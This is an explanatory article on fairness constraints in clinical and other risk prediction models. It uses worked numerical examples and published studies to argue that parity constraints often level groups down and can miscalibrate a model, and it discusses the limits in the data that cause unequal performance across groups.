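# Fairness constraints in predictive modelling: why they often help no group and can miscalibrate the whole model

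## Risk models, calibration and parity constraints

A clinical risk model uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of an outcome such as death during a hospital stay, readmission within thirty days, or a malignant tumour. Lenders use similar models to predict loan default, and courts use them to predict re-arrest. The models' error rates usually differ between men and women, between age groups, and between racial and ethnic groups, and machine learning researchers have built methods to shrink these differences. A parity constraint requires some statistic of a model's predictions to be equal across groups. Researchers disagree about whether such constraints leave anyone better off. The dispute centres on a few measures, which can be introduced with a table of forty patients.

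### Scores, thresholds and errors

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. The example below has forty patients in two groups. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives each patient one of only two risk scores, 20% or 60%.

| Group | Risk score | Patients | Came back | Did not come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
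| 1 | 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 15 | 3 | 12 |

The outcome occurs in 40% of group 1 and 30% of group 2.

Suppose the hospital acts on the scores by having a nurse telephone every patient whose score is at or above a decision threshold. The right threshold depends on the harm of a needless call compared with the benefit of a useful one, so it should rest on medical rather than statistical grounds, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found. The hospital chooses 25%, which means accepting up to three.

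At a threshold of 25%, the nurse calls the fifteen patients with a score of 60%. Nine of them come back (true positives) and six do not (false positives). The nurse does not call five other patients who come back. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 9 of 14, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 6 of 26, or 23%.

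Both rates change with the threshold. The ROC curve plots one against the other at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, measures how well the model ranks people. The AUC equals the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. The table contains 14 × 26 = 364 such pairs. The model orders 180 of them correctly and ties on 154, so its AUC is (180 + 77) / 364 = 0.71. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

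AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. At the usual threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours. However, the women had 23% more cancers than the scores predicted. Dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

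AUC does not measure calibration. A model is calibrated if predicted and observed risk agree, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the outcome. The model in the table is exactly calibrated, since 9 of the 15 patients given 60% came back, as did 5 of the 25 given 20%. A second model could give 50% wherever the first gives 60%, and 30% wherever the first gives 20%. It would rank the patients in the same order and so have the same AUC, but every score would be wrong by ten percentage points. At the 25% threshold, the nurse would have to call all forty patients.

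The absolute calibration error measures this as the average distance, over all patients, between the score and the observed risk at that score. It is zero for the first model and 0.10 for the second. In real data few patients share exactly the same score, so researchers first estimate the observed risk at each score with a fitted curve. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, average the absolute distance between score and curve. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, use the same name for the average squared distance, so the error figures in the two papers are not comparable.

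Training usually minimises log-loss, also called cross-entropy. A patient with score *p* adds −log *p* to the total if the outcome occurs and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not, so a confident wrong prediction adds a large amount. The average over the forty patients is 0.565 for the first model and 0.589 for the second. A model that gave every patient a score of 35%, the overall incidence, would have a log-loss of 0.647. Log-loss depends on both ranking and calibration. It is also strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities minimise it in expectation. Unconstrained training, known in machine learning as empirical risk minimisation, fits one model to minimise average loss over all the data, without regard to groups.

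Error rates at a fixed threshold are not proper in this sense. The hospital could raise its true positive rate to 100% by calling everybody. A change in a single error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better or worse, but much of the argument over parity constraints is about such changes.

### Four criteria

Let *A* be the group a person belongs to, *X* the recorded variables, and *f*(*X*) the score. Let *Y* = 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, and *Ŷ* = 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if not. The criteria relevant here all concern how these quantities depend on *A*.

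Demographic parity requires the rate of positive decisions to be the same in every group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is equal for all *a*.

The example violates this constraint, because the nurse calls 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2. A stronger version requires scores to have the same distribution in every group, which makes the rates equal at any threshold.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

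P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) is equal for all *a*.

In this example, 6 of the 8 patients in group 1 who will come back get the call (75%), compared with 3 of 6 in group 2 (50%).

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people without the outcome, so that false positive rates match as well:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) is equal for all *a*, for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

The false positive rates are 33% in group 1 (4 of 12) and 14% in group 2 (2 of 14). If equalised odds holds at every threshold, the groups have identical ROC curves.

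Calibration within groups requires the scores to mean what they appear to mean in each group separately:

P(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*X*) = *p*, *A* = *a*) = *p* for every score *p* and every *a*.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason for wanting calibration within each group. If a score of 60% corresponded to a higher observed risk in one group than in the other, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Sufficiency, a weaker condition, requires only that the observed risk at a given score be the same in every group, so a model can meet it even when its scores are wrong by the same amount in every group.

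The hospital's model satisfies calibration within groups exactly but fails the other three criteria. Critics of deployed risk scores have found a similar pattern.

### Why developers adopted parity constraints

The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's chance of re-arrest. Journalists led by Julia Angwin reported in 2016 that it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk and white defendants as lower-risk. Later analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the two sides were applying different criteria, and that the tool met only one of them.

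The standard example in medicine is a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that American health systems used to predict patients' future needs. The model underestimated the needs of Black patients because its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, and Black patients had had less access to care. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) treats Obermeyer's study as the one that brought fairness to the field's attention.

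*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity. It rejects two simpler remedies that had already been proposed. The first, deleting race or sex from the inputs, achieves little because other variables predict them. The second, demographic parity, has two faults. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the qualified applicants of one group and an equal share of unqualified applicants from the other. It also rules out even a perfect predictor, one with *Ŷ* = *Y* for every person, when incidence differs between groups. Equalised odds always allows the perfect predictor, so Hardt and colleagues could present it as aligned with the goal of accuracy.

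Hardt and colleagues also argued that equalised odds gives decision-makers an incentive to improve predictions for minorities. Under the constraint, a developer who starts from a given score can do no better in any group than the score allows in the group it serves worst. Poor prediction for a minority then worsens the decision-maker's results in other groups too, which is a reason to collect better data and variables for that minority. This argument assumes that the developer can collect them. Someone working with a fixed set of hospital records cannot, so the constraint worsens their predictions without prompting the improvements Hardt and colleagues hoped for.

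The criteria spread quickly. Software libraries such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 let any programmer use parity methods. The 2025 review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* reports that equal opportunity and equalised odds are the most common ways of measuring fairness in clinical prediction. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) still describes parity in model performance as the aim of most fairness methods. Opinion of the measures themselves has become less favourable, though. Matos and colleagues graded the 63 fairness metrics they found in the clinical literature and marked equalised odds "inadvisable despite being widely used" because it merges two error rates into one figure that is hard to interpret.

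### Where a developer can impose parity

A developer can intervene on the data before training, usually by reweighting the records, sampling more heavily from a small group, or transforming the variables into a representation that carries no information about group membership.

The developer can also leave the model alone and adjust its scores after training, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Each group gets its own threshold, chosen so that the rates match. For equalised odds, the groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The groups' ROC curves, which plot these two rates against each other, may not cross at a useful point, so the method sometimes has to randomise by flagging, with a set probability, people whose scores lie between two thresholds.

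Most of the experiments on clinical models intervene during training instead, by changing what the training minimises. The general form, which Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah use, is

minimise over θ:  (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ(*yᵢ*, *f*_θ(*xᵢ*)) + λ · *R*(θ).

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters and *N* is the number of people in the training data. The first term is the average loss ℓ, normally log-loss, and minimising it alone is unconstrained training. *R* measures disparity, and is zero when the chosen parity criterion holds and positive otherwise. For demographic parity, one simple choice of *R* is the squared difference between each group's mean score and the population's mean score, summed over groups. Computing the same sum only among people with the outcome gives a penalty for equal opportunity, and adding the matching sum for people without the outcome gives one for equalised odds. Stricter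 versions of *R* compare whole score distributions, not only their means.

The penalty weight λ determines how much the average loss can rise in return for a given reduction in disparity. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. This allowable rise grows with λ, and in the limit training selects the best-fitting model among those with no disparity. A hard constraint, which keeps *R* from exceeding a fixed threshold, works in much the same way.

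For the forty patients, the hospital model's mean scores are 40% in group 1, 30% in group 2 and 35% overall, so *R* = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and its penalised objective is 0.565 + 0.005λ. The model that gives everyone 35% has *R* = 0 and an objective of 0.647 whatever λ is. If these were the only two models available, training would produce the informative one up to a λ of about 16 and the uninformative one beyond that. In real training there are many models in between, so the result changes gradually as λ increases.

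Unconstrained training already reaches the lowest average training loss possible for the chosen type of model, so adding a fairness penalty cannot lower that average. The penalty can lower one group's training loss by raising another's. It can also improve predictions for new patients, either by luck or by reducing overfitting, so experiments are needed to determine whether any group benefits.

### Levelling down

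Parity criteria require a rate to be equal across groups but don't specify how high it should be. Equal opportunity is satisfied whether the nurse reaches 90% of returning patients in both groups or only 10% in both. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) attribute much of the trouble with parity methods to this omission.

In the example, the true positive rate is 75% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. The hospital could satisfy equal opportunity by either raising group 2's rate to 75% or lowering group 1's to 50%. To raise group 2's rate, it could also call a random half of that group's patients with a score of 20%, which on average would find 1.5 more returning patients and add six needless calls. To lower group 1's rate, it could call only two-thirds of that group's patients with a score of 60%. Two more returning patients in group 1 would then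 go without a call, and nothing would change for group 2.

Bringing group 1 down is an example of levelling down, which means reaching parity by making some group worse off and no group better off. The 35%-for-everyone model is a purer case, since it satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds but raises log-loss in both groups, from 0.59 to 0.68 in group 1 and from 0.54 to 0.62 in group 2. Mittelstadt and colleagues also use the term for methods that help the worse-off group but harm the better-off group in a way that doesn't contribute to that help. Their example is a lung-cancer screening model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developers first raise the detection rate for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. If a gap remains, they can close it only by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low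 risk. Those patients lose their follow-up, and Black patients gain nothing. On the narrow definition, the second step is levelling down, but the two steps together are not, because they leave Black patients better off. Since authors differ on the definition, a count of how often levelling down occurs is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses.

### The claim and its parts

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues argue in the introduction to their 2022 paper that training a model under a parity constraint "often does not improve the model for any group". It can also reduce the model's fit or miscalibrate it for all groups, including those for whom the unconstrained model performed poorly. They say this happens because the data differ between groups in ways that limit how well any model could score on the metric for each group.

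The 2022 paper presents this claim as a known concern, not as its own finding. It cites six earlier works for the claim, including the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues and the 2020 experiments of Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah on hospital records. Its own experiments cover worst-group training, which tries to improve performance for the worst-performing group rather than make groups equal. So the paper supplies the wording of the claim, but most of the support has to come from elsewhere. The words "often" and "can" also leave room for constraints that help.

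The sentence combines three assertions, and each could be true without the others.

Testing whether a fairness constraint helps any group requires comparing the constrained and unconstrained models within each group, on patients whom neither model met in training. A smaller gap between groups isn't enough to show a gain, because the gap also shrinks when the better-served group does worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that fairness studies routinely publish only the gap. The answer also depends on what counts as a gain. When the hospital raised the true positive rate of group 2 to 75%, group 2 gained by that measure. But each extra patient found meant four needless calls, and the hospital had set its threshold on the view that three was the most it should accept, so by its own standard group 2 was worse off. Net benefit, discussed in a later section, weighs true positives against false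 positives in this way.

**Fit and calibration get worse.** These also need to be measured within each group, since an overall figure can hide the damage. The model that gives everyone 35% is perfectly calibrated over all forty patients, but its predictions are five points too low for group 1 and five points too high for group 2. The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because patients whose scores are too low go without treatment, while those whose scores are too high get treatment they may not need. Developers can repair calibration more easily than ranking. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by fitting a simple regression to its scores, which brought predicted and observed risks closer together. This cannot improve the ranking, because it leaves the patients in the same order.

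**Limits in the data explain why models perform unequally across groups.** This causal explanation is hard to test because nobody can directly observe the best achievable performance for a group, which is the value of a metric that an ideal model would reach given the recorded variables. That model would return the true probability P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), or P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*) if it may also use group membership. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) restates the point that models that do as well as possible for every group do not in general do equally well for every group. Unequal performance could also come from having too few patients from one group, a model too simple to fit both groups at once, or outcomes that clinicians recorded less reliably for some people. These explanations suggest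 different remedies. If a model serves a group badly because it is too simple, a better model or a different training method could raise that group's performance enough to close the gap. If the recorded variables carry less information about that group's outcomes, no method of training on those variables will do so, and a developer who insists on parity can reach it only by lowering performance for the other groups.

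Pfohl, Harris and colleagues attach two conditions to their argument. The data must represent the population in which the hospital will use the model, and predicting the recorded outcome accurately must serve the purpose of the decision. The cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined fails the second condition, because a model can predict spending perfectly and still direct care away from people who need it.

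## Theory: why the best achievable performance differs between groups

Every model makes the same prediction for two patients with identical records, even if one will have the outcome and the other will not. The more often patients with identical records have different outcomes, the lower the best achievable performance, and this can happen more often in one group than in another.

### A test that works better in one group

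A hypothetical screening test is used in two groups of 1,000 people. Each group has 200 people with the disease, and in each group the test puts 250 people in a high-risk class and 750 in a low-risk class. The groups differ only in how many of the 200 people with the disease are in the high-risk class.

| Group | Test class | People | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 250 | 160 | 64% |
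| A | Low | 750 | 40 | 5.3% |
| B | High | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| B | Low | 750 | 120 | 16% |

A model can give each person the risk in the last column. Its scores are then calibrated within both groups, since 32% of the people in group B with a score of 32% have the disease, and the same holds for the other rows. The scores are also the true probabilities given the test result and the group, so no model that uses only those two variables can have a lower expected log-loss.

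The test is still far more useful in group A. A clinic that flags everyone in the high-risk class finds 160 of the 200 cases in group A (a true positive rate of 0.80) and wrongly flags 90 of the 800 healthy people (a false positive rate of 0.1125). In group B it finds 80 of the 200 cases (0.40) and wrongly flags 170 of the 800 healthy people (0.2125). The AUC is 0.84 in group A and 0.59 in group B.

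A cleverer use of the same results cannot bring group B up to group A's rates. The clinic knows only one thing about each person in group B, so any rule it adopts amounts to flagging some share *q* of the high-risk class and some share *r* of the low-risk class:

true positive rate = 0.40*q* + 0.60*r*

false positive rate = 0.2125*q* + 0.7875*r*

To match group A's false positive rate of 0.1125, the clinic does best by flagging people only from the high-risk class, where cases are more common. It can flag 53% of that class, which finds 21% of the cases. To match group A's true positive rate of 0.80 instead, it has to flag the whole high-risk class and two-thirds of the low-risk class, which raises the false positive rate to 0.74. No values of *q* and *r* match both rates. The clinic could still equalize the rates by making its decisions in group A worse, and the next section calculates the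 effect of doing so.

The argument also holds for tests with more than two results. Any decision rule processes the recorded variables, perhaps with some randomness added. Processing can lose information about the outcome but cannot create any, which statisticians call the data-processing inequality. David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that anything a decision-maker can achieve with a noisier version of a dataset is also achievable with the original. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves that the inequality still holds when the decision-maker may use only rules that satisfy a fairness constraint.

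### Noise, bias and variance

A real model usually performs worse than the best achievable, and the gap may be larger in one group than in the other. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these gaps from the limit itself. They imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and averaging each group's error over the resulting models.

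Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the recorded variables. It reflects causes of the outcome that nobody recorded. Bias is the error that arises because the average prediction of the trained models differs from the best possible one. Variance is the error that arises because individual models scatter around their own average. Theorem 1 of the paper states that a group's expected error is the sum of these terms:

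error = noise + bias + variance

The gap between groups A and B, which Chen and colleagues call the discrimination level, is therefore

gap = | (noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B) |.

For squared error, the terms add up as written. The theorem also covers the error rate of yes-or-no predictions, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. For these, the "average" prediction is the majority vote of the trained models, and the noise and variance terms need weights because a model that disagrees with a mistaken majority is sometimes right by chance.

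In the screening example, the noise in squared error is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a person's true risk. It is 0.095 in group A and 0.155 in group B. A model that used only the test result would assign a risk of 48% to everyone in the high-risk class and 10.7% to everyone in the low-risk class. These scores differ from the true risks by the same amounts in both groups, which adds a bias of 0.0085 to each group's error. Adding group membership as an input removes that bias and lowers the error in both groups, but the gap between them stays at 0.060.

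If the groups differ in bias, the type of model is probably too rigid to fit both, and the remedy is a more flexible one. A straight line, for instance, may fit a group whose data lie along a nearly straight part of a curve and miss a group whose data lie where the curve bends. If the groups differ in variance, the remedy is more training records, especially from the group with fewer of them. Variance can also differ because the groups' variables have different distributions. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses one predictor shared by two groups and finds that, for this reason, the same estimation error can increase one group's prediction error more than the other's.

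Neither a better model nor more records of the same kind will reduce noise. For that, somebody has to measure new variables.

By Proposition 1, if noise differs between two groups, a model can have the same expected error in both only if it has additional information, or more bias or variance than the best possible model. For the errors to be equal, differences in bias and variance must cancel the difference in noise, and the best possible model has no bias or variance. In the screening example, group B's squared error cannot fall below 0.155, so parity would require group A's to rise from 0.095 to at least that level.

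Chen and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods trade a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance. Restricting a model during training or correcting it afterwards raises one group's bias, and randomising some of the model's decisions has the same effect as raising one group's variance. They think the trade makes sense only if the model is close to the best possible one and nobody can measure additional useful variables.

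### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied the decomposition to three prediction tasks, and the gaps turned out to have different causes.

The first used the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. It shows whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women did. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, without using sex as an input. It missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women. Among people who earned less, it wrongly labelled 11% of the men and 3% of the women as high earners.

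To find out how much of this more data would cure, they trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a learning curve to the errors in each group:

error(*n*) = α*n*^(−β) + δ

Here *n* is the number of training records, and α, β and δ are constants fitted separately for each group. The first term shrinks as *n* grows. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which consists of noise and the bias inherent in the type of model. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the model above. The gap in false positive rates would stay at about 0.08. A developer who imposed parity on a model trained with 1,000 records would therefore have given up accuracy partly to close a gap that more records would have narrowed.

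Noise seemed to account for much of the rest. One method of estimating it, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours in the data, put the lowest possible error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Few women earned over $50,000, and labelling every woman a low earner would have been wrong only about 10% of the time, so the lower range for women does not mean that the variables were more informative about them.

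Chen and colleagues then looked for the subgroups where the gap was widest, to see which new variables might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that a finer classification of managerial jobs might reduce the gap.

The intensive-care study used the clinical notes of 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital to predict which of them would die there. The model, a logistic regression on word frequencies in the first 48 hours of notes, had an AUC of 0.81. Its error rate differed significantly among five ethnic groups. Group size did not explain the pattern, since the error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the data, while White patients made up 71%. Death rates did not explain it either, since 10.3%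 of Hispanic and 10.9% of Black patients died, yet the model's error rates for these two groups were very different.

More training data lowered the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps. But among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients recorded as "Other", and the learning curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and more detailed histories for these patients instead. The exact figures are uncertain because the dataset had only 832 Hispanic and 583 Asian patients, and few of them can have had cancer.

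Baumgartner and Koch (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to find subgroups in 223,228 chest X-rays on which a model had to detect an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 90% across these subgroups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded details such as demographics. A developer who compares only demographic groups can therefore miss the patients for whom the model is least accurate.

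Zink and Luan (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 Americans, some of whom had delayed or gone without care, for example because of its cost. For 78% of the medical conditions examined, the health records of patients with poor access to care matched their own reports less closely than other patients' records did. Adding the self-reported conditions to a risk prediction model raised its sensitivity for patients with poor access by 11.2 percentage points and narrowed the gap with other patients. Sensitivity alone does not measure how much information the self-reports added, but the result fits the theory that an apparently fixed gap between groups can come from what the hospital happened to record.

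In the third task, Chen and colleagues predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Reviews of books by women made up 18% of the data and had a mean squared error of 0.358, compared with 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The fitted learning curves levelled off at almost the same value for both groups, which suggested that the gap came from variance and bias rather than noise. To check, they held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's, so extra data from the smaller group could remove the gap, and a parity constraint would have been the wrong remedy here.

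### Ideal models on representative data

Even a perfect model, with unlimited data and no bias or variance, would generally perform differently across groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues use causal diagrams to describe how the groups' data can cause these differences. A later section covers biased samples and labels.

Under covariate shift, the recorded variables *X* have a different distribution in each group, but P(*Y* | *X*), the risk for a person with given values, is the same. Suppose the risk of stroke depends on age and blood pressure in the same way in two groups, but one group includes adults of all ages and the other consists almost entirely of people in their seventies. Even an ideal model would rank patients less well in the older group, where risks are similar, than in the mixed-age group, where they vary widely.

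Under outcome shift, *X* has the same distribution in both groups, but the same values of *X* imply different risks because of an unrecorded factor. Two groups of asthma patients might have the same ages, prescriptions and past admissions, while one group lives in damp housing that triggers attacks. Patients in damp housing would then have a higher risk of readmission than patients in the other group with identical records.

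In these examples the recorded variables help to cause the outcome, whereas a disease causes its symptoms and affects test results. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group, but people who have it show the same pattern of symptoms in both groups, as do people who don't. Suppose that influenza affects 40% of one group and 10% of the other, and that in both groups 80% of people with influenza have a fever and 20% of people without it do. Flagging everyone with a fever satisfies equalised odds, because the true positive rate is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups. However, a patient with a fever has a 73% chance of influenza in the group where it is common and a 31% chance in the group where it is rare. An ideal model given each patient's group would use these different probabilities as scores. At a threshold of 50%, it would flag patients with a fever only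 in the group where influenza is common, so improving the model would make it violate equalised odds.

Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but presents differently. For example, heart attacks might be equally frequent in both groups but cause chest pain less often in one. Chest pain would then be less useful for identifying heart attacks in that group.

The screening test is a case of presentation shift, because the disease is equally common in groups A and B but the test detects it less often in B. The figures alone would also fit outcome shift, since the test puts the same share of each group in the high-risk class. Only knowledge of what causes what can distinguish the two. To address presentation shift, the clinic needs a test that works better in group B, whereas to address outcome shift it needs to find an unrecorded cause of the disease.

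Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. Pfohl and colleagues study both simple and mixed cases, and ideal prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of them. It guarantees equalised odds only under label shift, and then only if the model has no access to group membership. An ideal model that uses group membership is always calibrated within groups, so any gap in its performance comes from how the true risks are spread in each group. In group A the true risks are 64% and 5.3%, far enough apart to separate most cases from most healthy people, while in group B they are 32% and 16%.

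This suggests a way to investigate an observed gap. If a model performs worse in one group because its members are older, the gap should disappear in a comparison of people of the same age. Pfohl and colleagues develop the idea into a procedure they call controlled evaluation. The developer chooses a control variable *V*, which can be the recorded variables, the outcome or the model's score. The developer then reweights the whole population so that *V* has the same distribution as in the group of interest. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that somebody with their value of *V* belongs to that group. The result is a difference:

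*T* = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

If *T* is zero, the distribution of *V* explains the group's difference from the population average. If the model has no access to group membership, *T* should be zero under covariate shift when we control for the recorded variables, and under label shift when we control for the outcome. Controlling for the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same observed risk in every group.

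Simulations with 50,000 training records for each kind of shift generally matched these predictions. Adding group membership to the model improved log-loss in every setting except covariate shift and a case where the other variables already revealed the group. It did not reliably improve both error rates, and a gain in either sensitivity or specificity often came with a loss in the other.

Pfohl and colleagues then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 to compare six racial and ethnic groups. One set of models predicted which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000, and another predicted which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions in nearly every group, and differences in the recorded variables did not generally explain the gaps in performance. For income, the improvement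 was smaller and those differences explained more of the gaps, so the income data were closer to covariate shift. Nobody knows how well an ideal model would have performed on either task.

One gap in the income data probably came from the model. The smallest group combined 8,910 American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The same score corresponded to a different risk for them than for others. Adding race and ethnicity as a variable did not correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group was so small. But separate models don't always help. When Chen and colleagues tried them, error rose in every group because each model had fewer records to learn from.

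Controlled evaluation would not reliably have caught a problem like this. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership, even a very bad one, gives *T* = 0 after controlling for the recorded variables, because it is equally bad for people with the same values in either group. The procedure can show which differences between groups accompany a gap in performance, but it cannot show that the model has reached the best achievable performance.

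### How close existing methods come to the limit

Without a fairness constraint, noise limits how well a model can perform. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calculates how accurate any classifier could be on a given population if the performance gap between groups had to stay below a chosen size. Plotting this maximum accuracy against the permitted gap gives a curve called the fairness Pareto frontier. The paper uses the frontier to measure aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the data. Epistemic discrimination arises from developers' choices and is the distance between an actual model and the frontier.

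Nobody can search every possible classifier, so Wang and colleagues search combinations of error rates. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group describe a classifier's performance. Many combinations, such as 0.80 and 0.1125 for group B, are impossible because no processing of the data could produce them, and Blackwell's theorem identifies which ones. When the variables take only a few values, the calculation is like the one with *q* and *r* above. For richer data, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that excludes impossible combinations step by step and gives an upper bound on accuracy.

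They compared this bound with existing fairness methods on four datasets: the Adult data, the COMPAS re-arrest data, German credit records and the mathematics scores of American high-school students. The best methods came close to the bound. Hort and colleagues had counted nearly 400 fairness methods in a 2022 survey, and Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more for standard datasets like these brings diminishing returns.

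To remove sampling error, Wang and colleagues trained the models on the whole of each dataset and tested them on records drawn from it. This favoured the methods, and the results do not show how well the methods would work for new people. The frontier measures accuracy over the whole population, so a method can lie on it without improving predictions for either group.

Missing data was the exception. In the Adult and COMPAS datasets, Wang and colleagues erased 10% of the entries for one group and 10%, 50% or 70% for the other (women in Adult, African-American defendants in COMPAS), then filled each blank with the variable's most common value. As they erased more of the second group's data, the frontier itself fell, because that group's outcomes became harder to predict and the constraint required similar performance for the other group. The fairness method they tested could still shrink the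 gap, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

Some of that loss may have come from how they filled in missing entries. Replacing a missing entry with the most common value hides the fact that it was missing. By the data-processing inequality, losing that information cannot raise the best achievable performance and may lower it. A model that also received a record of which entries were missing might have done better.

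An example from van Rooyen shows why a parity constraint reduces accuracy so much when a test is noisier in one group than in another. Suppose one test is wrong for 10% of people in each of two equally large groups, while another is never wrong in one group and wrong for 20% of people in the other. Both tests make the same number of mistakes overall. Now suppose a decision-maker sees only the result of the uneven test, not the person's group, and must satisfy equalised odds. In the group where the test is perfect, the true positive rate is the share of positive results that the decision-maker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative results flagged. In the other group, each rate is a mixture of those two shares. The rates can match across groups only if the two shares are equal, so the decision-maker has to ignore the test. With the even test, the rates match whatever shares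 the decision-maker flags, so the constraint does not reduce accuracy.

### Why the limit is hard to estimate

In the screening example, hundreds of people share each test result, so counting cases is enough to find the true risk. In detailed medical records, hardly any two patients match, and each patient has only one outcome. Chen and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Antos, Devroye and Györfi that estimates of noise are not guaranteed to converge without further assumptions about the data.

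The estimates by Chen and colleagues show how hard noise is to measure. The nearest-neighbour method put the noise for men in the income data at 10% to 19%, while a method based on the statistical distance between high and low earners put it at 0.1% to 4%. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one of them is wrong. The learning curves for book reviews levelled off at a squared error of about 0.001, which would mean that the text of a review determines its star rating almost exactly. That is hard to believe. They also report that the noise was difficult to recover by extrapolating learning curves, even in a simulation where they knew its true value.

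*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that avoids extrapolation. It requires only each person's group and the probability *p* that the person has the outcome. Without a parity constraint, the lowest possible share of wrong predictions is found by taking the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* for each person and averaging the results. It is 13% in group A and 20% in group B. With a constraint, the most accurate classifier uses a different threshold in each group, and the method searches for the thresholds that give the desired gap.

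The probabilities are hard to obtain. For one of their tests, Sharma and colleagues used photographs that many people had labelled, and took the share of people who chose a label as its probability. This method cannot be used for a patient who either died or did not. For the Adult data, they used the scores of a logistic regression as the probabilities. Their estimated limit was lower than the error of nearly all the fairness methods they compared it with, but it cannot be more reliable than the regression.

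Good calibration does not solve this problem. A model that did not use the screening test, the most useful variable available, and gave everyone in group A a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated. A developer who took its scores for the true probabilities would estimate the group's noise as 0.16 in squared error, when it is really 0.095, and would wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

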